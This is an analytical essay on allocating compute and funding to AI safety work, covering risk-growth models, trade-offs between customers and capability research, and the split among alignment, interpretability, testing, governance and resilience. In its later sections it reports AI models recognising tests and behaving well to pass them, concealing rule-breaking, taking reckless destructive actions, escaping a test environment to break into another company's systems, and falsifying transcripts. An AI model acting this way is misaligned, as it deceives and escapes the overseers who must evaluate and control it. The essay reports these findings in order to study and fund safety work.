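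Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to existential risk in a model he drafted alone in 2019 and issued as a working paper in 2020, which later became his paper with Trammell. In the 2019 draft, both workers and scientists can go into either consumption or safety. The yearly risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is total consumption and H is total safety output. If both double, the risk is multiplied by 2^(ε − β), so a fixed safety share keeps the risk constant only if ε and β are equal. If ε is larger by 0.5, the risk grows by 41% with each doubling, and a society that never raised its safety share would eventually destroy itself.

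If the value people place on extra consumption falls quickly enough as society grows richer, the best policy steadily moves workers and scientists into safety, even if people care little about the distant future. But if safety technology easily outpaces the danger and people still want more consumption, the best safety share shrinks towards zero.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the model, objects that no single decision-maker weighs humanity's risks against its consumption. Even the largest country is a small part of the world, and politicians think about their own term in office, so a rich world could keep spending too little on safety. This is a strong objection to using the model as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it to advise someone who controls a budget.

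Gan reaches a different conclusion from Aschenbrenner about timing and recommends more safety work relative to customer services early in the most dangerous period. In his model, the danger ends with that period, safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, and the regulator values customer services equally at every date. A company that expects a short, dangerous transition should therefore not rely on Aschenbrenner's result to delay safety work until it is richer.

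### Unknown returns and scarce researchers

Uncertainty about what safety spending achieves doesn't by itself justify spending nothing, though it is an obvious objection to any target. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that technical work might not solve the problems in time. In the square-root example, if safety research is equally likely to achieve a or nothing, its expected value is a/2. With b at 2a, the best share falls from 20% to 6%. Part of that spending would also help to find out which case is true, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

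Another objection is that safety researchers are scarce, so a company that tripled its safety budget overnight might mostly pay the same people more or fund weak projects. This is a good reason to grow gradually. If a safety team can grow by 50% a year without getting worse, a company with a fixed research budget could raise safety's share from 6% to 20% in about three years. If the rest of its research also grew by 50% a year, the share would stay at 6%. The objection applies less to compute, since existing researchers may be waiting for chips.

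People on both sides also confuse average and marginal returns. Suppose a company's first $100 million of safety research prevented $1 billion of expected harm, an average return of $10 per dollar. If the best projects are finished, the next $10 million might prevent only $8 million of harm, less than the money spent. Conversely, a team may have a poor average return because it spent years building tools with little to show for it, yet one more large experiment could finally give useful results.

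The small amount of safety work so far makes high marginal returns more likely but doesn't prove them. People may have neglected a problem because they had no promising way to tackle it.

### Choosing a provisional share

A company can get some evidence about its marginal returns before it sets the safety share. It could ask its safety team to list its best unfunded projects, and its capabilities team to list its weakest funded ones. Someone outside both teams should then judge which would do more good. If the safety projects are clearly better, the safety share is too low, even if nobody can say by how much.

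The company can then choose a share that would not be disastrous under any ratio it thinks plausible. Suppose it believes that b could be anywhere between a and 4a, so that with square-root returns the best share could be anywhere from 50% to 6%. If it chooses 6% and b turns out to equal a, or chooses 50% and b turns out to be 4a, it loses 14% of the good it could have done. A share of 25% loses at most 4% anywhere in this range. A quarter is therefore a sensible provisional target for a company with these beliefs, but one with different beliefs about returns should repeat the calculation.

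Gan uses a similar method in a more detailed model and finds that committing to a constant safety share before learning how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse. The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities, because learning about such work changes which shares a regulator can accept.

The company should raise the share if good safety projects still lack money at the new level, or if each extra dollar achieves about as much as before. It should stop raising the share, and perhaps lower it, if chips set aside for safety research sit idle, if new hires repeat one another's work, or if the problems they study disappear anyway as models improve.

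Failures are harder to interpret. If a new model behaves dangerously and existing methods can't fix it, safety research may be worth more because the problem is more serious, or less because the methods don't work. Even if the failure lowers a, moving money from safety to capabilities would be a strange response, because the failure also makes a more capable model less desirable, which lowers b. If b becomes negative, the company should slow its capability research whatever share it gives to safety.

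## Choosing what gives way to safety research, and when

If a company's chips are all in use and it decides to raise its safety share, it has to take the extra compute from either capability research or serving customers. Buying more chips doesn't avoid the choice, because the company could have used the new chips for either of those too.

Taking compute for safety research from customers makes their service worse straight away, but new models still arrive on time. If the compute comes from capability research instead, current service stays the same and better models arrive later. That delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to current risks. Gan's paper on compute compares the two sources in a mathematical model.

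### What applications lose

Applications include paid inference for customers and applied research, and a cut would affect the two differently. Applied research develops new uses for existing models. For instance, a hospital team might test whether a model can spot tumours in scans. The team would probably spend most of its money on staff, data and trials, and it could either buy inference from a frontier company or run a small open model on its own computers.

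If a frontier company takes compute from its customers, the hospital team may face higher prices or usage limits, but only if it buys from that company. If the company takes compute from capability research, the team can carry on but gets the next model later. That could be the greater loss if current models can't yet read scans well enough. A government that moves grants from applied research to safety faces a different choice, because it would be cutting the team's salaries. Gan's model covers only compute inside a frontier company, so it doesn't apply to that decision.

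The model combines all customer services into one index, in which a question about a tumour counts the same as one about a holiday. In the model, the value of these services grows with the square root of the compute they use, so taking away 10% of customers' compute reduces that value by only about 5%. This is realistic if customers give up their least useful queries first. If the company cuts everyone's access equally, the loss could be larger.

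### A model of the choice

Gan considers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period:

growth of capability = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The productivity of research when models have capability F is φ(F), which rises tenfold over the period because better models help to build their successors.

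The square root means that research capacity doubles every 12 months. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, in which the company accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of capacity. If it halves its research share, it needs √2 times as many units, measured at the original share, or 2.59. It reaches that total when 2^(t/12) = 3.59, at month 22.1. Halving capability research delays completion by only 4.1 months. Without the growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

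Safety knowledge, S, grows with the share of compute that goes to safety research, s:

growth of safety knowledge = σ × [½ + ½√(s/5%)]

σ is the amount the company learns each month when safety's share is 5%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company can learn a good deal from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10% raises learning by only about a fifth, because ½ + ½√2 is 1.21.

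The third equation gives the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of capability] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger from having models of a certain capability, and it accumulates for as long as the company stays at that level. The second is the danger from training stronger models, and it depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of research at the 5% share cuts later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, and a year at 10% cuts it to about 29%. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

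### Where the numbers come from

In the baseline, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. With this split, there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during the takeoff period. Half of the cumulative hazard comes from having the models and half from training them. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months.

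The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also suggests minimum compute shares for safety and for customers. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also supposed that legal limits on each company's risk could reduce the 75% to around 40%.

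Gan treats the 40% risk as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and calculates that this research would need a productivity of σ = 0.086 a month. This figure rests on an illustrative guess about a different policy, and nobody has measured it. If the pause had reduced the risk only to 50%, safety research would be about 30% less productive than in the baseline.

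### Taking compute from customers

Gan first caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its 50% of compute, the company can raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8% under this cap. This cuts customers' compute by about 22%, to 35.2% of the total. Safety knowledge grows 36% faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

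The company can reduce the risk further, with the same effect on customers, by concentrating the extra safety compute early. In a simple schedule, safety gets 25.8% of compute until capability reaches 0.3 on the scale, after about 12 of the 18 months, and then returns to 5%. This reduces the risk to about 52%. The best 12-step schedule Gan found reduces it to about 51%. That schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5% after about 15 months, leaving no extra safety compute for the last three months, when most of the danger occurs.

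### Why early safety work is worth more

Safety knowledge lowers only the hazard that comes after it, so it helps more when gained early. That alone would not justify such a steep decline, because three quarters of the baseline hazard still lies ahead after 15 months. The growing loss of services to customers has a larger effect. By month 15 the company has far more chips and better AI models, and the model's equations imply that taking one percentage point of compute from customers gives up about four times as much in services as it did at the start.

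That factor of four depends on a questionable assumption. In the baseline, learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so a 5% share produces as much learning in the first month as in the last, when it represents eight times as many chips. If the part of learning that uses compute instead grew with the square root of total compute, what customers lose relative to what safety research gains would rise only about 1.7 times by month 15, so early safety work would still be better, but by less.

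Better AI systems might also make later safety research more productive. In Gan's baseline, capability research becomes ten times as productive by the end while safety research becomes no more productive, which seems to undervalue late safety work. Still, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute could rise at some point only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the period, and it might not rise even then. Early findings may also stop working on stronger models, which is another reason to save some effort for later. In a variation where half of the protection from early knowledge disappears by the end, the full-speed risk is 87%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% reduces it only to 77%.

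The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay to capability research for late in takeoff, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It criticises fixed compute shares because most of the time they gain comes at low levels of capability. In Gan's model, by contrast, the best cuts to capability research come mostly at the start, because an early cut delays every later AI model and the extra months pass while models are still relatively safe.

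The disagreement is largely about whether a month of safety research is worth more once advanced AI can do much of it. Gan's 3.16 figure doesn't settle this, because it concerns the balance between safety and customers, not the best time to slow down. A company could reasonably start expensive safety work early and still keep the option of slowing down later.

### Customers or capability research?

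To decide which source is better, Gan compares how much hazard each removes with how much customers lose. The comparison starts from the constant split above (50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers) and moves one more percentage point into safety. Taking that point from capability research delays completion by 0.11 months and reduces the cumulative hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers. The benefit of having more time to learn is more than five times the harm of longer exposure.

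But customers also lose from the delay. Better models reach them later, and so does any compute freed when the takeoff period ends. In the model, the company no longer needs capability research at that point and can offer the chips to customers. If customers can use all of them, their share rises to 95%. If they can't use any, perhaps because the chips suit training better than inference, their share stays at the original 45%.

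The table shows the effect of one percentage point in each case. At full speed, customers receive about 31.3 index units of services during the takeoff period, and the cumulative hazard is 1.39.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research, and customers can use all the freed compute | Taken from capability research, and customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
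| Loss of services | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Fall in hazard per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

In the second column of numbers, delay loses so much value that customers should give up the compute instead. In the third, capability research should also give up some. The two sources break even if customers could use a 63.5% share after the takeoff period. If customers could use more than that, taking compute from them loses less value than taking it from capability research.

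The value of services grows with the square root of compute, so going from 35.2% of compute to 95% would raise that value by 64%, while going to 45% would raise it by only 13%. The two sources are equally good when finishing raises the value by about 34%. A company should therefore be indifferent between them at a threshold of 35.2% × 1.34², or about 63.5% of compute.

Whether safety research takes compute only from customers or also from capability research matters little at first. If customers can use none of the freed compute, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk under the best 12-step schedule by less than one percentage point. The choice matters more if society accepts larger losses of services. By the time customers have lost 30% of the value of their services, they have only 22% of the compute, and taking another point of compute from them does more harm than taking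 it from capability research, even if they could use all the freed chips. If the limit on their losses is 69%, the best 12-step schedule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30% risk, compared with 21% for the best one that also slows capability research.

### What Anthropic's accounts suggest

The 63.5% threshold applies to a company that uses half of its compute for capability research. A company that uses more can give up a point at a lower cost, since the point is a smaller fraction of its research. With a research share of 65%, each point delays completion by 0.09 months and the threshold rises to 97%. Customers can never receive that much in the model, because safety keeps 5%. Above a research share of about 64%, capability research should therefore pay however much of the freed compute customers could use. (This 64% is a share of compute before the takeoff period ends, and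 it is only a coincidence that it is so close to the other threshold.)

Judging by its accounts, Anthropic seems to be above this level. Gan calculates that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. If most of that was capability research, extra safety compute should come from slowing that research. Anthropic also reports that demand for compute has exceeded its supply. This favors taking compute from customers instead, since they could use whatever became free when capability research ended, but in the model the high research share outweighs this consideration.

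This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the 73% also includes free users, internal use of Claude and some safety work. If those took more than about 9% of the total, capability research's share would be below 64%, and the answer would again depend on how much freed compute customers could use. The figures are also in dollars rather than compute, and they change quickly. In 2025 the same calculation for Anthropic gave at least 62%, just below the level where the answer changes. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI's research share was about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic expects its compute figures to shift if companies agree to slow down together, but the model keeps its starting shares fixed.

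### When moving compute to safety raises risk

If the company learns nothing from safety research, moving compute to it from capability research makes a catastrophe more likely, because the company spends more time at each dangerous level without gaining any protection. Suppose models in use have a constant 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. Halving capability research would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1 and raise the chance of a catastrophe from this source from 30% to 36%. The danger from training stronger models would stay the same, because the company would still train them all.

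Gan proves this only for a lasting cut. A short pause at the start could still reduce the risk without any learning, because the company's compute would keep growing during the pause and the company would then pass through the dangerous levels faster.

The result requires safety research to be useless, which is unlikely, but poor safety research also changes which source of compute is better. When safety research is only a tenth as productive as in the baseline, giving it more compute still reduces the hazard, whether the compute comes from customers or from capabilities research. But taking it from customers reduces the hazard more, because slowing down adds more exposure than the extra learning removes. The comparison reverses at about 16% of baseline productivity. A company with little faith in its safety research should therefore be less willing to slow down to make room for it, though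 it might have other reasons to slow down.

### Safety work that advances capabilities

To study capability spillover, Gan counts each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. If the extra safety compute came from compute used to serve customers, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5% would then speed up capability research by about 2%. At that share, spillover would raise the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%.

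The best response to this much spillover is to do more safety research. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for part of the service they lose, so a regulator can take more compute from them without exceeding the limit. A regulator who knew about the spillover in advance could reduce the risk by another 5.4 points. In the ten cases without spillover, not knowing how well safety research works adds at most 0.28 points of risk. Finding out whether safety work advances capabilities would therefore be more useful than finding out exactly how productive it is, at least within the range Gan tests.

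This conclusion would be harder to defend in a race between companies. The model has only one company, so the spillover never helps a competitor. If the company published its safety work, every rival could use the same improvement, and capabilities might advance faster across the whole frontier.

### What changes the answer

Gan varies many of the assumptions to see how far the threshold moves. "Depends" in the table means the better source still depends on how much freed compute customers can use.

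| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends |
| Full-speed risk anywhere from 5% to 90% | 63.5% | Depends |
| Takeoff period of 9 months | 60.6% | Depends |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 60.9% | Depends |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no compute | 75.2% | Depends |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
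| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Value of services grows with compute to the power of 0.25 | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Value of services grows with compute to the power of 0.75 | 42.9% | Customers |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

The total risk doesn't affect the choice because it scales the benefits of both sources equally. This is useful because people disagree widely about that number. Someone who believes the full-speed risk is 25% should accept the same threshold as someone who believes it is 75%. If the risk is 25%, the best 12-step schedule that takes compute from customers would reduce it to about 14%. People do need to agree on how research responds to compute and how much customers value their last few queries.

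Some evidence on the second question comes from a study of the market for language models, cited by Gan, in which a 1% fall in price raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If prices reflect the value of the last query, this implies that customers value additional queries much less than their first ones, even less than the 0.25 row assumes. Capability research would then be the better source by a wide margin. But customers may respond more strongly once they have time to build products around cheaper AI, which would make their compute more valuable and weaken this argument.

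Two results are more robust than the threshold. Diverting customers' compute to safety research mainly at the start lowers the risk more than diverting a constant share, by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points, in every version of the hazard Gan tries. The case for slowing capability research also gets stronger as customers give up more compute, even when safety research is only a tenth as productive. But the claim that it hardly matters whether capability research contributes compute fails when the research share is 65% and customers can't use the freed compute. Allowing cuts to capability research then lowers the risk by 8.5 points instead of 0.9.

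None of these tests can show whether the assumed hazards are realistic. Gan chose those hazards to reproduce the AI Futures Project's examples, and all the variations keep the same basic equations. The 58% and 51% figures are therefore useful for comparing policies within the model, but a company shouldn't quote them as forecasts of what a larger safety share would achieve.

### What the model leaves out about rivals

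The model covers one regulated company and represents its competitors only by a rule that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. That limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan's main results involve delays of at most 5.5 months, so the limit doesn't affect them. The model can't represent the possibility that a rival American company is much closer behind, or that any rival speeds up when it sees the first company slow down.

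Gan's paper on competing companies suggests that this omission matters. In its model, if a regulator made each of three racing companies use 25% of its compute for safety but let them choose their own speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common slower pace, it would be about 4%. Getting everyone to slow down is therefore much more important in the model than deciding who gives up compute for safety.

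It would also be hard to persuade a company to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that it won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to develop AI that improves itself. A regulator looking at Anthropic's accounts might want the extra safety compute to come from capability research, but Anthropic would have a strong reason to take it from serving customers instead, so that it could keep up with its rivals.

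Even serving customers less could eventually slow research. In the model, the company's compute doubles every six months regardless of its sales. In reality, the company would earn less and might be able to buy fewer chips, which would leave less compute for both capability and safety research.

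## Dividing safety effort among alignment, interpretability and governance

A company or funder that has set aside money and compute for safety has to choose how to divide them among alignment, interpretability and governance research, safety testing, and societal resilience. Societal resilience means preparing software maintainers, hospitals and others to limit the damage when AI fails or someone misuses it.

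### What each line could deliver

| Line of work | What success would bring | Main costs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Models that do what people intend even when nobody is checking | Researchers, and compute for many training runs | Tests that show whether the training worked |
| Interpretability | A way to learn what a model is planning without trusting what it writes | Specialists, and compute to run and study models | Access to a model's internal activity |
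| Safety testing | Reliable warning of dangerous abilities and behaviour before release | Compute, expert testers and realistic test environments | Access to unreleased models, and models that behave the same when tested |
| Governance | Developers who use the best safety methods and slow down when necessary | Mostly salaries, and years of negotiation | Political support, and measurements good enough to enforce rules |
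| Societal resilience | Less damage from the failures and attacks that nobody prevented | Spending by many organisations outside AI | Early warning of new dangers, and time to prepare |

Comparable budgets for the five lines are hard to find, but two grants indicate the rough scale of funding. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. From 2021 to 2023 it gave $25.4 million to Redwood Research, which works on AI control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its alignment training has failed).

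Alignment research has given companies models that behave well most of the time, but nobody can yet guarantee that they always will. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models but slightly less so than the earlier Mythos Preview, and that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. By September Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

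Safety testing has had some clear successes. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to match what hundreds of outside participants in its reward programme could find together.

Rare failures are much harder to test for. If a model behaves catastrophically once in a million runs, 100,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Testers would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Outside reviewers also depend on companies for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to rely entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic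 could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR expects different terms in future.

Resilience is the newest of the five as a research priority. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made it a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. New AI models have increased the number of security holes found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which helps defenders only if someone fixes the holes before attackers use them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are an estimated three to 12 months behind the best closed models. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so society has roughly that long to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears.

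### Where the effort goes now

The 2026 classification of conference papers also sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields. The table combines them into broader groups.

| Group | Papers | Share | Subfields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | Interpretability |
| Alignment | 648 | 28% | Alignment training (457), overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors (164), theory of agents (27) |
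| Defences for models in use | 559 | 24% | Resistance to attacks (298), safeguards (199), monitoring (53), control (9) |
| Safety testing | 341 | 15% | Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286), tests for dangerous capabilities (55) |
| Governance and strategy | 34 | 1% | Policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8) |
| Other | 89 | 4% | Safety of many interacting AI systems (45), scheming and deception (34), models trained to misbehave for study (5), biological risk (3), AI welfare (2) |

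Governance probably gets more than 1% of all safety effort, because that figure covers only machine learning conferences and governance researchers mostly publish in policy reports and law journals. A separate tally of grants shows $18.4 million going to governance in 2023, compared with $24.6 million for technical safety. It found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, probably because companies pay for much of that work themselves. A funder would therefore underestimate the effort going into governance by looking only at papers, and into interpretability by looking only at grants.

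The paper count also doesn't show whether researchers study models in the laboratory or products that people use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined this for five AI companies and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of their 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety and reliability research. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk settings such as medicine and finance, or harms such as misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers covered behavioural problems such as sycophancy, and none from either group studied addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

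These percentages, which are shares of all the generative AI papers, are rough because Strauss and colleagues found the relevant papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The search could miss a study of bad medical advice if its title and abstract contained none of those keywords. But only about a quarter of the medical papers it found were safety research, so 4% may be too high.

Companies have the records needed to study harm from their products, but publishing what they find could invite lawsuits. More grants for this research would achieve little unless companies also shared data with outside researchers, who are willing to publish but lack the records. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving these researchers access, with legal protection for both sides.

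The Singapore Consensus groups technical research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control after release, and resilience. It singles out growing misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and AI systems that resist oversight, for instance by recognising tests. It also lists priorities for each kind of risk, which for biological weapons include filtering dangerous material out of training data and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The conferences have published three papers on biological risk in eight years, so the papers seem far from matching the priorities in this area. An agenda with so many contributors is a good way to find gaps, but this one doesn't recommend a share of effort for each area or name any projects to cut.

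### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda helped found the field but now thinks its most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably out of reach.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends that goal. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He points out that an honest model and a scheming one could behave identically in every test and differ only in their internal workings. He also argues that people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from current ones.

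Gao's evidence of progress concerns circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in small models they built to be easy to understand. Gao also admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. His next target is a fully understandable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

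The Alignment Research Center has a similarly ambitious plan. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of tracking the structure a model acquires during training and using it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. If this worked, they could reduce even one-in-a-million failures without first seeing one in a test. The plan's central tool, an estimator that works on a wide range of computations, doesn't exist yet.

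Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main aim in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, describes the team's new approach, which is to start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's activity as a small number of features that people can hopefully understand. It had measured how accurately these features reproduced the original activity, but couldn't say how useful a given level of accuracy was. When the team later tried the features on practical tasks, they were often no better than simpler tools, though they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

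The team's favourite example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and they only partly understood what the model was doing.

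Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift during 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

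Interpretability has contributed to several safety assessments. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carried much of the original information. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that interpretability methods regularly picked up signs of concealment and rule-breaking while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none.

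*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the practical turn, objects that the describing model can make things up and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a description. The criticism is fair because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer it by checking their case studies with independent methods. For now, such a tool is better for suggesting what to investigate than for declaring a model safe.

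Researchers can also use interpretability to check other safety work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, which is one of the Singapore Consensus's priorities for open-weight models. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A funder who paid only for unlearning research might have counted these methods as successes.

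But interpretability seems to have played no part in investigating one of 2026's best-known incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report on its investigation. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and they couldn't run the main model. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

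The two camps disagree less about budgets than one would expect from their arguments. Google DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. One commenter on Gao's post thinks full human understanding is unattainable but still wants research to include most of the ambitious projects. Another worries that practical tools will become less effective, because training a model against a detector also teaches it to avoid detection.

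In 2025, Google DeepMind's team argued that an extra researcher would usually do more good on practical work. The best choice may have changed since then, because Anthropic's team has also moved toward practical work, making it less neglected and ambitious work more neglected. Commercial interest could reverse this. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. Cammarata argues that neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought, but other researchers are divided on this.

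### Does governance now deserve more than technical work?

The July incident is also one of the better arguments for governance. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on those agents. OpenAI could have caught them without a scientific breakthrough. The Singapore Consensus argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Some technical researchers have also turned to governance. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, moved from technical research to policy and public communication.

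The opposing argument is that rules can only require what someone knows how to measure. A regulator who had required Sonnet 4.5 to pass Anthropic's alignment tests would have seen a perfect score and approved the model, and hiring more inspectors would not have revealed the 8%.

Both arguments can be right about different risks. The share of harm that a safety method prevents is roughly its effectiveness multiplied by the share of AI use it covers. A method that is 60% effective and covers 30% of use prevents 18% of the harm. Doubling its coverage would prevent 36%, while raising its effectiveness to 80% would prevent only 24%. But if the method is just 5% effective, doubling its coverage raises the harm prevented only from 1.5% to 3%, so finding a better method is worth much more.

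The Singapore Consensus describes the science for addressing child sexual abuse imagery as comparatively mature and identifies adoption and common standards as the main obstacles, so extra money for this problem should go mostly to governance. The science is less mature for loss of control over advanced AI, where models can recognise tests and existing methods may not work on more capable systems. Cutting technical research on that problem to pay for governance could leave regulators with nothing useful to require.

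This calculation leaves out rules that slow AI development, which could help even without a good safety method. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a shared slower pace reduces the risk far more than a larger safety share does. But companies would agree to such a pace only if they could check on one another. Checking requires technical work, such as building hardware that lets a company prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets, so some of the most useful governance spending might go to engineers.

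The choice also depends on who is funding the work. A company has a conflict of interest when it funds research on the rules it should follow, so foundations and governments have more reason than companies to put extra money into governance. A frontier company is better placed to do technical work that requires its unreleased models.

### Spreading the bets

When nobody knows which approach will succeed, a funder must choose whether to concentrate the budget or diversify. Suppose there are two approaches, and one that can work still fails with probability e^(−2x), where x is its share of the budget. Such an approach fails 14% of the time with the whole budget, 37% of the time with half, and always with nothing.

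If only one of the two approaches can work and each is equally likely to be the right one, a funder who backs a single approach has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one and failing for certain. The right approach still has a 14% chance of failing with the whole budget, so the total chance of failure is ½ × 14% + ½ × 100%, or 57%. If the funder splits the budget evenly, the right approach gets half the money and the chance of failure is 37%.

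The answer changes if success requires both approaches, or if either would be enough:

| Situation | Failure if one gets everything | Failure if each gets half |
|---|---|---|
| Only one can work, and nobody knows which | 57% | 37% |
| Success requires both | 100% | 60% |
| Either is enough, and both can work | 14% | 14% |

The second row assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. With half the budget, each succeeds 63% of the time, so both succeed 40% of the time. In the third row, the split makes no difference, because each dollar reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion whichever approach it funds.

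Real safety plans mix these situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims about training, alignment tests and monitoring. Monitoring can back up the training by catching misbehaviour that training failed to remove. But confidence in the training depends partly on the tests, so if models can tell they are being tested, both parts of the argument get weaker.

A funder doesn't need to split evenly if it has a favourite. If only one approach can work and the funder believes with probability p that it is the first, the best share for that approach is

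x = ½ + ¼ ln(p/(1 − p))

If p = 70%, the funder should give the favourite 71% of the budget. It should give the favourite everything only if p is at least 88%. People who want to abandon a whole line of safety research are therefore making a very confident claim, at least if returns diminish in this way.

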